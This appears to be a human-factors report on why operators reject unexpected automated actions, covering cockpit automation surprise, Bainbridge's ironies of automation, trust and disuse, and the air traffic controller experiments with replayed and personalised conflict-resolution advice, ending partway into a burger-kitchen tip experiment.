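# Why human operators reject unexpected AI actions: trust, surprise and the cost of checking

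## Unexpected automated actions: terms and early research

People who run live systems, from air traffic to power plants and online services, often refuse or reverse automated actions they did not expect, including some that would have worked. Suppose an engineer is alone on the night shift at a waterworks. At 2:40 a.m. the control software stops one of the three pumps that fill the town's reservoir. The engineer would have kept all three running, because demand usually rises from about 4 a.m. The software may have responded to a vibration reading that nobody has looked at yet, or a sensor may have failed. Restarting the pump takes one click, but finding out why it stopped takes about ten minutes, because the engineer has to open the maintenance log, compare two charts and possibly wake a colleague.

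The engineer is an operator, a person responsible for keeping a live system running who can accept, change or undo what the automation does. Stopping the pump was an unexpected action, one that differs from what the operator would have done or predicted, whether or not it was correct. Restarting the pump would be an override, a human decision to replace, reverse or switch off an automated action. If the software had recommended the stop and waited for an answer, that would have been an advisory. The ten minutes are the investigation cost, the time and attention needed to find out whether an unexpected action was right. A system's transparency is how much it shows of the reasons for its actions. A display with the vibration reading next to the stopped pump would have reduced the investigation cost.

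### Unexpected, wrong and unexplained

An automated action can be unexpected, wrong or unexplained, and each can occur without the others. People easily assume that an unexpected action is wrong, and that an unexplained one is both unexpected and wrong. Suppose the software unexpectedly stops a pump because a bearing really is about to fail, and the screen shows the vibration reading. That action is neither wrong nor unexplained. If a level sensor has read low all month, so that the pumps run too long every night and everyone on the shift knows why, the action is wrong but neither unexpected nor unexplained. An action can also be unexplained but expected and correct, as when an engineer has watched the software raise the pressure at six every Sunday for years, always to good effect, without ever learning the reason.

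*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people do or do not rely on machines. It cites work in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, and experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. Predictability therefore has some effect apart from the size of the error.

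The term "wrong" also needs a definition, because engineers and operators use it differently. In this report, an action is wrong if it serves the goals of the operation worse than another action available at the time. Software can follow its specification exactly and still take a wrong action in this sense, and airline pilots encountered many such cases in the 1980s.

### Automation surprise in airline cockpits

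The "glass cockpit" replaced many of the older dials with computer screens and gave pilots a flight management system, a computer that could steer the aircraft along a programmed route, including climbs and descents. Earl Wiener, a researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying crews of one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two American airlines. Wiener (1989) reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* that the pilots liked flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. About 55% of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. This was even though the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised", as Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*. He summarized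 the pilots' trouble as three questions they commonly asked about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

Ratings of this kind show that surprise was common but not what surprised people. To find out, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for specific incidents. They described it in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Only 135 pilots replied, so the answers are a better guide to the kinds of surprise than to how often each kind happens. Twenty-five reports came from pilots who could not picture the computer's calculated descent path, and 28 concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded.

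In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started its descent. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path. No equipment had failed, but the computer was using a cruising altitude that no longer matched the flight.

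Sarter and Woods followed this with a simulator experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits; the other six were finishing their training. The flight included situations chosen to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding. For example, just before take-off, the experimenters asked how the pilot would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, so if the pilot pulls the levers back, they will move forward again unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure without this step. Of the four who included it, one believed it was just standard procedure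 and did not know its purpose.

Later in the flight, eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The take-off question tested pilots' knowledge rather than their actions, and two said they would have held the levers back anyway. Even so, these were wide gaps in knowledge for professional pilots.

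The standard treatment of automation surprises is a 1997 handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. An automation surprise occurs when an operator finds that automation has acted, or failed to act, in a way they did not expect from their understanding of it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the display gives weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next. Crews in their studies generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, so they often had little time to recover. MITRE's *Failure to Launch*, a guide to how people react to AI, applies the concept to newer systems and adds that AI can make the problem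 worse because its decisions change over time.

*Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found about three surprises per pilot per year, of which fewer than one in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state. Some of the other surprises may have ended harmlessly only because a pilot stepped in, so a harmless outcome does not mean that the automation was right.

Pilots in the cockpit studies did sometimes reject automated actions. One crew could not get out of the automatic approach mode when air traffic control ordered a sudden turn, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. Other pilots told Sarter and Woods that they had lost confidence in the flight director, the bars on the display that show where to point the nose, after it commanded movements that seemed wrong or needlessly abrupt. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their airlines did not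 use certain features. But the researchers were trying to explain confusion, and nobody counted how many of the rejected actions would have been fine. Familiarity does not remove the unease quickly, either. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed pilots of the 757 and its sister aircraft, the 767, a decade after Wiener. Individuals grew more comfortable as they gained experience, but attitudes across the whole group had barely changed.

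### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already given a general reason to expect this kind of trouble. She observed that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

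Taking over has become harder for three reasons. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Finally, operators usually take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than average.

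Monitoring automation is also hard, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens. More fundamentally, if the computer took over the decisions because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, which leaves the operator no clear standard for accepting or refusing them.

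That conclusion is too strong for some work, because a person can sometimes confirm a result they could not have produced, as when a reservoir stays full all morning on two pumps. It holds when the result comes late or waiting for it is dangerous, because the operator can then only compare the machine's choice with their own. An unexpected action fails that comparison by definition. Bainbridge saw a remedy, which was to have the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that means giving up better methods. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees cannot trace the decision back to find where the disagreement starts.

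Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and its most vivid evidence is an anecdote about an automated plant she knew of, where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She links this to skill and status, because a worker reduced to monitoring has a job that is both boring and responsible. She does not report whether the plant ran better or worse on manual.

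Woods and Sarter's interviews led them to believe that badly designed automation causes so few accidents because skilled people keep compensating for it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument in the same direction, and treats variation in how people work as an asset that most engineered safeguards depend on. An override that managers may see only as waste may therefore have been a safeguard working, though only the facts of the case can settle whether it was.

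### Disuse and the basis of trust

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center, defined four terms for classifying such cases. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, meaning that the operator accepts automated output they should have rejected. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effects on the people who must work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse by operators.

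Lee and See give an example of each failing. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of healthy checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About ten in every eleven alarms will be false, although the designer can truthfully call the system 99% accurate. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that most of the alarms are false, but will still miss the real faults.

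The example also shows why a count of overrides is of little use by itself. A rejection can be called disuse only if one knows what the rejected action would have achieved, and a plant's records seldom include that.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so an operator can trust a controller without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to engage it. Trust draws on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and how reliably it has done it), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

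Lee and See write that a gap between what the operator expects and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. They take this point from earlier work by Jens Rasmussen and colleagues, not from an experiment of their own. Their three-part scheme suggests that trust can fall despite good performance because the operator's idea of the process was mistaken, and the operator no longer knows what else the system might do.

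Rejecting an automated action can then make further rejections more likely. An operator can keep watching a system that only supplies information, even without relying on it. But when a system acts, such as by running a pump, switching to manual control prevents the operator from seeing how it would have performed. The waterworks engineer who restarts the pump, for example, does not learn whether two pumps would have been enough. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover after automation improves.

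### Four explanations and a strong claim

Why, then, would an operator reject an unexpected action that was good? The early research suggests four answers, and they lead to different predictions.

One is that surprise is evidence of error, and that operators are right to treat it so. Imagine a choice between two actions, only one of them right, with an operator who is right with probability *p* and a system that is right with probability *q*, their errors being independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so the chance that the system is right, given a disagreement, is

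*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

If an operator is right 90% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, a disagreement lowers the system's chance of being right from 95% to about 68%. Extra suspicion is therefore reasonable, but accepting the system's action is still the better choice. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting is better only when the operator is more reliable than the system. Disagreement is weaker evidence of an error when a problem has many good solutions. If this explanation is right, operators should reject fewer actions as a system proves reliable.

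Another explanation is that operators reject an action because checking it would take too much time or effort, not because they have concluded that it is wrong. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge also quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most tasks under light load but overrode it much more often under heavy load. The effort of checking cannot fully explain refusal, because a person with no time to check could equally accept the action blindly, which is how overreliance happens. Something else must make refusal the default. If the effort of checking matters, though, a display that shortens the check should change how often people refuse.

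Operators may also reject an unexpected action because it disrupts a plan already under way. Woods and Sarter collected complaints from pilots, including "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." They point out that dealing with automation tends to take the most work when the pace is highest and the operator has the least attention to spare, a pattern Wiener had named clumsy automation. An action that is correct on its own may still upset other things the operator has arranged around the old plan. If this disruption drives rejection, operators should resist the same action less when it comes early, before anyone has committed to a plan.

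The last explanation is that operators expect to be blamed. Woods and Sarter write that after an accident, reviewers who know the outcome ask how the crew could have missed the critical information, and developers reply that the system performed as designed. Lee and See mention a related possibility, that people who share a task with a machine feel that the final responsibility is theirs, whereas with a human partner they feel that they share it. The researchers they cite proposed this to explain a difference in how people delegated work, but had not tested it directly. An operator who accepts an odd action that fails must answer for it, while the loss from rejecting a good one may never be discovered. Blame could also encourage operators to accept odd actions, if their organisation punishes people for departing from the computer's instructions. Rejection should therefore depend on who is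 held responsible for which outcome, and a more accurate system would do little to change that.

Some people who build or sell automation draw a bleaker conclusion, that operators reject unexpected actions regardless of their quality. If this strong claim is true, operators reject good unexpected actions as often as bad ones. A milder claim, which can be true even if the strong one is false, is that operators reject unexpected actions more often than equally good expected ones.

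Existing work already counts against one form of the strong claim. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, trust fell as reliability fell, with a steep drop somewhere between 90% and 60% reliability, depending on the system. Those figures concern a system's record over many actions. An operator could respond sensibly to that record and still be unable to tell a good surprise from a bad one. The strong claim would then hold for single actions but not for systems over time. A fair test has to keep the quality of an action fixed and vary only how closely it matches the way the individual operator would have solved the problem, which researchers call strategic conformance. Experimenters have run that test with air traffic controllers.

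## Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers suit this test because their main problem usually has many good answers. A controller in charge of a block of high-altitude airspace has to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose one aircraft is flying west and another north, at the same height and speed, and both will reach the same point in four minutes. Controllers call this a conflict. They can turn either aircraft to pass behind or in front of the other, turn both a little, or change the speed of one. They have no agreed standard for choosing. Passing behind adds fewer miles and needs less watching afterwards, but some controllers prefer to divide the delay between the two flights.

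*Strategic Conformance*, Westin's 2017 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a simulation in which nine trainees each faced this conflict four times without knowing it was a repeat. Between them, they solved it in sixteen different ways. Five experienced controllers, also with four attempts each, used eight different solutions. A solution that looks odd to one controller may therefore be safe and be another controller's usual choice.

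Several projects to build software that recommends such turns failed because controllers would not accept it. Researchers suspected that the software's solutions differed too much from the controllers' own. They had no reliable way to test this, because even a program modelled on controllers' methods might not solve a given conflict the way a particular controller would.

### Replays presented as automation

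The MUFASA project, part of a European programme to modernise air traffic control, avoided this difficulty by not using software to solve the conflicts. Its researchers recorded how controllers solved them and later showed the controllers their own solutions as a computer's recommendations. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early report of the experiment, and Westin's thesis describes it in detail.

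Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were working high-altitude traffic, three were finishing their on-the-job training and one worked in a tower. The group was professional but fairly junior, with an average of 2.5 years of experience.

In the first week, each controller handled sixteen two-minute scenarios by hand, at four times real speed. Each scenario contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The sixteen consisted of four versions each of four scenarios. To disguise the repetition, the researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left. Controllers could change headings and speeds but not altitudes, and a ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings would lead to a conflict.

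The researchers spent the next two weeks sorting the solutions by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether its heading or speed had changed, and in which direction. They then prepared two kinds of advisory for each controller. A matching advisory replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict. A non-matching advisory used a colleague's solution that was workable but differed in at least one of these respects.

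In the fourth week, the same controllers faced the same conflicts with help from what they believed was automation. A beep sounded, a line on the screen showed the proposed heading, and the controller had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it. If the controller did nothing, the advisory lapsed in some runs and took effect in others. Controllers seldom let the time run out, and the researchers found no difference between the two arrangements, so they combined them.

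The researchers told the controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. So controllers who rejected an advisory had no reason to think it was dangerous. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any of the advisories as their own solutions.

### A quarter of the replays refused

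Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 66%. They accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and answered them faster. All three differences were statistically significant.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standardised, average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
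| Average time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The researchers were most surprised that controllers rejected about one in four replays of what were supposed to be their own solutions. TU Delft reports 61 rejections out of 256 replays (23.8%) on its project page, while Westin counts 64 (25%).

These figures support the milder claim from the previous section, that operators reject unexpected actions more often than equally good expected ones. Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of replays of their own. But they still accepted most of their colleagues' solutions, and if they would have rejected a quarter of the advisories even with a match, then something other than the mismatch must explain more than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions. The experiment did not test the strong claim,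 that quality makes no difference. Every advisory was safe, so the results could not show whether controllers would have caught a bad one.

The two kinds of advisory may also not have been equally good. The researchers made sure that colleagues' solutions worked but did not match them for efficiency, and they acknowledge that the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions over others. In one of the four conflicts, all sixteen controllers regularly had the same aircraft pass first. A colleague's "different" solution to that conflict either differed only in detail or came from a rare occasion when a controller had the other aircraft pass first, and a solution may be rare because it is worse. Part of the 18-point gap could therefore reflect controllers' sensible judgment about quality.

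Controllers were slowest to respond when they refused non-matching advisories, taking 7.2 seconds. This counts against the idea that they refused strange advice by reflex, since reflexive refusals should have been the quickest responses. Westin had expected the opposite and calls the result puzzling. One reading is that refusal took work, because a controller had to understand the proposal, compare it with an alternative and decide that the alternative was better. Non-matching advisories took one second longer, which is little extra time for investigation, although it represented four seconds of traffic because the simulator ran at four times real speed.

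Traffic had almost as large an effect as matching. Controllers accepted 75% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones. This conflicts with the old observation, quoted by Bainbridge, that operators overrode a computer more under heavy load. Busy controllers may have cut their evaluation short and accepted any advisory that would work. In the final chapter, Westin favors the explanation that busy controllers did evaluate the advice, while controllers in quiet traffic had time to try out alternatives.

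A third possibility is that advisories in quiet traffic were more likely to reach controllers who already had a plan, which is when the disruption explanation predicts the most resistance. In the manual runs of the first week, controllers usually acted before the simulator's conflict warning in the two quiet scenarios and only after it in the two busy ones. With only two scenarios of each kind, the experiment cannot separate the effect of traffic level from the peculiarities of the conflicts.

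### Looking for the cause

The researchers considered three reasons why controllers might reject their own solutions. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one week to the next, they may distrust machines or dislike advice from anyone, and the display may not have let them see what the advisory was for. A follow-up project examined all three and ran from November 2014 to August 2015, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* page. Westin, Borst and Hilburn presented the results in December 2015 in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

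To study consistency, the researchers used recordings of the nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers who had each solved the right-angle conflict four times. By a loose definition of "the same way", all fourteen solved it the same way at least three times out of four. Seven regularly sent the aircraft they were steering behind the other one, four regularly sent it in front, and three did each twice. Only three regularly turned the same aircraft in the same direction. The controllers' descriptions of their preferences also didn't always match what they had done. In seven people's solutions, one particular aircraft regularly passed behind the other. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody proposed sending that aircraft behind, and four proposed the reverse.

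Westin found a similar pattern in the Shannon recordings. Depending on the conflict, between seven and all sixteen of the controllers kept to the same passing order in at least three of their four attempts. They were much less consistent in how they achieved it, such as which way to turn an aircraft and how far.

Inconsistency of this kind must account for some of the rejected replays. If a controller solves a conflict in their usual way three times out of four, an exact replay of the other solution would look like someone else's. But a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain all the rejections. Controllers refused 43% of their colleagues' solutions. If a quarter of the replays were out of character, and controllers refused those at the same 43% rate and accepted all the others, they would have refused about 11% of replays, which is less than half the actual figure.

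Two details of the method could explain some of the rejections. According to the 2015 paper, some of the original "replays" were averages of a controller's several attempts, not exact copies, so they may not have matched anything the controller had done. Controllers also watched each scenario continue after they had solved the conflict by hand. Some may have seen that their solution was clumsy and, three weeks later, rejected it for good reason.

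To test whether the machine label caused the rejections, the researchers gave the five experienced controllers the same kinds of advisory in two sessions. They said the advice came from another air traffic controller in one session and from automation in the other. Each controller received four advisories that counted towards the results, one matching and one non-matching under each label. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20. The one they rejected was a matching advisory labelled as automation, which fits a bias against machines, but a single rejection could have many causes.

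Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One participant explained that they had "no reason to distrust them". This was harmless because every advisory was safe, but the same habit would become overreliance if an advisory were unsafe. It also means that an acceptance rate can overstate how much operators agree with a system.

Early timing may have contributed to this near-total acceptance. The researchers showed each advisory 20 seconds into the scenario so that controllers would judge it before they had a decision of their own to defend. When working by hand, controllers had first acted after 53 seconds on average, and never before 32 seconds. No controller received the same advice later, however, so the study cannot show how much the timing mattered.

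The controllers' questionnaire answers differed from their decisions to accept or reject solutions. On average, they leaned towards seeing the supposed human's solutions as safer, more efficient and, most strongly, closer to how they would have solved the conflict themselves, although the solutions under the two labels were identical. Two of the five controllers were neutral on every question, so the preference came from three people. Larger experiments with members of the public give fuller evidence on the effect of human and machine labels.

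The nine trainees saw half of their advisories with the original ring of safe and unsafe headings, and half with a fuller diagram that also showed what would happen at other speeds. They said the fuller diagram made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution, but was more cluttered. They accepted 72% of advisories with either display. They accepted 77.8% of matching advisories and 66.7% of non-matching ones, but the difference was not significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports the same experiment and conclusion.

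The trainees' result is weaker than the percentages suggest. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories of one kind and 12 of 18 of the other, a difference of only two. Even if every advisory were an independent trial, an experiment would need roughly 100 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one at Shannon. In the study of labels, participants accepted 95% of advisories, which left little room for either the label or the match to make a difference.

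Westin points out a further flaw in the display test. The trainees had recorded their own solutions with the simpler display, but they tended to use more speed changes with the fuller one. An advisory that matched how a trainee worked with the simpler display may therefore not have matched how they worked with the fuller one, and with the fuller display the trainees gave their highest agreement ratings to the non-matching advice.

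The follow-up did not establish why the Shannon controllers had rejected their own solutions. Westin and colleagues conclude that the controllers' inconsistency could have been the cause and that they lack the evidence to blame the label or the display. A more direct check would be whether the people who varied most when working by hand also rejected the most replays. The 2015 study could not check this for the original result because it tested different people.

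### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the disguised replays with advice that computer models had helped to generate. Its 34 controllers were also more experienced, averaging 21 years in the job in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the results of 32 of them in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, excluding two because of data errors.

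Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn whenever it detected a conflict. The advice came in three versions. Personal advice followed that controller's habits. Group advice came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from a program that had learned by trial and error, without using the controllers' solutions, to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

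The researchers combined each of these with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the safe and unsafe options, and the highest added a written explanation, including the intended distance between the two aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, one with flight paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

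Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, or change it more substantially. Only the Swedish group could reject it, so the project has no simple rejection rate to compare with the one from Shannon. Its agreement ratings are easier to compare.

Personal advice did not come first in every conflict, as it should have if matching were all that mattered. In Italy, for the 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed with the optimised advice significantly more than with personal or group advice. They also altered it least, changing the distance between the aircraft by about half a nautical mile, compared with about one and a half for the other two. In Sweden, for the 134-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice well below both personal and group advice. For Sweden's other conflict, personal and optimised advice both did better than group advice.

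The researchers' labels "personal" and "optimised" seem to have poorly described what the controllers experienced. For the 68-degree conflict in Italy, the controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to how they would have solved the problem than the advice meant to copy them. The personal models were weak. The researchers had too little data to train a separate network for each controller, so they worked out each person's habits from six attempts at the same conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent in those attempts, but most varied in which aircraft they moved and which way they turned it.

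The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and was for a turn of about 15 degrees, with a target separation of about seven miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half, later than most of the personal advice, and the target separation was more than ten miles. Late advice is more likely to disrupt a plan, but lateness cannot fully explain the low ratings, because controllers rated the optimised advice for Sweden's 68-degree conflict well even though it came just as late.

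The distance between the aircraft explains more of the controllers' responses. The researchers divided the controllers at each site into those whose usual separation was close to the optimised advice's target and those whose usual separation was further from it. The first group generally responded better. For the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the full explanation on screen, the typical controller in that group kept the advised separation, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

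That comparison helps explain the results on transparency. More explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, and any trend was toward less favourable responses. Controllers whose preferences were close to the advice responded the same or better as they saw more information, while the others tended to give lower ratings and make larger changes. Once the screen stated that the advice aimed for ten miles, a controller who normally used seven could immediately see that they disagreed.

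This second finding is based on only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of country and conflict make 84 possible comparisons between the groups. About four of those would be significant by chance. The researchers report eleven, one of which is in the opposite direction. The overall pattern therefore probably reflects some real difference, but each individual result is weak evidence.

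Westin and colleagues sensibly conclude that transparency should help people decide if a solution suits the situation, whether or not they then accept more of them. This complicates the explanation that operators reject solutions because checking them takes effort, since a display that shortens the check can lead to more or fewer refusals, depending on what operators find.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) turns the project's results into twenty design guidelines. The paper sorts systems by whether a controller would have done the same thing and whether the controller can see the system's reasons. A system that does something strange is "stupid" if its reasons are hidden and "peculiar" if they are visible. A system that does what the controller would have done is "confusing" without visible reasons and "perfect" with them. The paper reports that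 the greatest benefits came from "confusing" systems, and concludes that a system that does the right thing does not need to be transparent.

The evidence is too thin for that, because transparency had no significant overall effect and personal advice did not consistently do better. The grid also equates what the controller would have done with the right solution, although controllers can be wrong. A person who accepts advice because it looks familiar has no protection when the familiar solution is a mistake, and hiding the reasons removes one of the few ways to notice. Under another, more careful guideline, a system should look for the best solution rather than make imitation its main aim, take account of the individual's preferences where it can, and explain any advice that goes against them.

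### Trust needs use, and use needs trust

The MUFASA researchers were interested in imitation mainly as a way to get a new tool accepted in its first months. Westin and colleagues describe a possible paradox: a controller may not trust a system until they have used it enough to know how it performs, but may not use it until they trust it. Even an excellent tool could fail this way, because nobody would use it enough to learn how good it was. Lee and See describe distrust sustaining itself in the same way, except that their operator has tried the system and given it up, while this controller never properly starts using it.

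The researchers propose starting with advice that closely matches what each controller would do anyway. As controllers come to use and trust the system, it would gradually depart from their habits and recommend better solutions. This is a hypothesis that neither MUFASA nor MAHALO tested. Their experiments compared matching and non-matching advice within a few hours of simulation, whereas gradual divergence would have to run for months.

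The Shannon result gives the idea some support, since matching raised acceptance by 18 percentage points among people who had no history with the system. But controllers still rejected a quarter of the advice that was meant to match. A tool must also learn a person's habits before it can start from them, and in MAHALO, 36 recorded conflicts per controller were too few to train a model of each controller. Separation distance may be a more realistic place to start, since it is a single number that a controller could set.

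A harder problem is that the early period would teach the controller to trust the system for agreeing with them. Suppose a system copies someone's solutions for three months and every one of them works. That record shows that the controller is good at the job, but it is almost no evidence of how often the system is right when the two disagree, which is the only time its advice can improve anything. The controller would then extend their trust to those disagreements, where it has no basis. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform.

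Small steps could make up for this if controllers saw the results. In air traffic control they often would, because a turn succeeds or fails within minutes. A controller who normally leaves nine miles between two aircraft can accept advice to leave eight and watch them pass. After fifty such cases, the controller has evidence about the system's advice at eight miles and some reason to consider seven. The method would work less well where results take weeks to appear or where nobody can tell what the operator's own choice would have achieved.

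Matching a system to each individual also has a drawback for the group. Controllers work in pairs and hand their traffic over to colleagues at the end of a shift, and their training makes them work alike so that others can follow what they are doing. If a system solved conflicts in one controller's style, actions which that controller expected could surprise the one who takes over.

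## Laboratory experiments on rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Every advisory in the air traffic experiments was safe, so controllers had no bad ones to catch. To test whether people can tell good surprising advice from bad, researchers need tasks with known right answers, so that they can control the quality of the advice. Most of these tasks are simpler than air traffic control, and many participants are members of the public.

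### A correct tip that looks wrong

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, built a computer game set in a burger kitchen. The player assigns tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps, or "ticks", as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The workers differ in speed, and players learn how long a worker needs for a task only by assigning it.

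| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 tick | 4 ticks | 6 ticks |
| Sous-chef | 2 ticks | 8 ticks | 2 ticks |
| Server | 3 ticks | 12 ticks | 1 tick |

In the harder version of the experiment, participants first played two rounds with all three workers and learned to keep the server away from the stove. They then played four rounds without the chef, during which some of them saw the tip "Server should cook twice."

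The tip looks wrong because the server takes 50% longer than the sous-chef to cook a burger. Their combined cooking time is 40 ticks if the server cooks two of the four burgers, 36 if the server cooks one and 32 if the server cooks none. But the two work at the same time, and a sous-chef who cooks all four burgers cannot chop or plate anything during those 32 ticks. Giving the server two burgers frees the sous-chef for other work, and it is the only way to finish in 34 ticks, the fastest possible time. The researchers asked participants in an easier version of the game, who always had the chef, to imagine that the chef had left. The tip these participants chose most often was that the server shouldn't cook.

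An algorithm found the tip in the records of 172 earlier players. The researchers first trained a neural network to play the game well by trial and error. From its play they estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the score a player could expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing well from then on. Each tick costs one point, so a difference of one point in *Q* means one tick saved. The algorithm then went through simple rules about which worker should do which task, and calculated for each rule the average over the recorded games of

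Σ [*Q*(*s*, the action under the rule) − *Q*(*s*, the player's own action)],

where the sum runs over all the decisions in a game. "Server should cook twice" came out best, with an expected saving of 2.32 ticks. This method tends to produce unexpected advice, because a rule that players already follow saves them nothing.

The researchers then assigned 1,011 new participants at random to four groups. One group saw the algorithm's tip and one saw no tip. Another saw "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had most often chosen to pass on. The last group saw "Sous-chef should plate twice", which came from a cruder program that looked for common actions in the best strategy without asking how much they mattered. Nobody knew where their tip had come from. These are the average times, in ticks, for the four rounds without the chef:

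| Tip | 1st round | 2nd round | 3rd round | 4th round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server should cook twice (algorithm) | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| Server should cook once (earlier players) | 38.3 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| No tip | 38.7 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| Sous-chef should plate twice (cruder program) | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The algorithm's tip helped most, although it improved the average time by less than one tick compared with no tip. In the last round, though, 19% of the players who saw it achieved the fastest possible time, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other groups. Yet most players did not follow it. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, a follow-up by Lee and Sinchaisri presented at the HICSS conference in 2026, reports compliance of 24–48% for the algorithm's tip, depending on the round, and 83–88% for the earlier players' tip.

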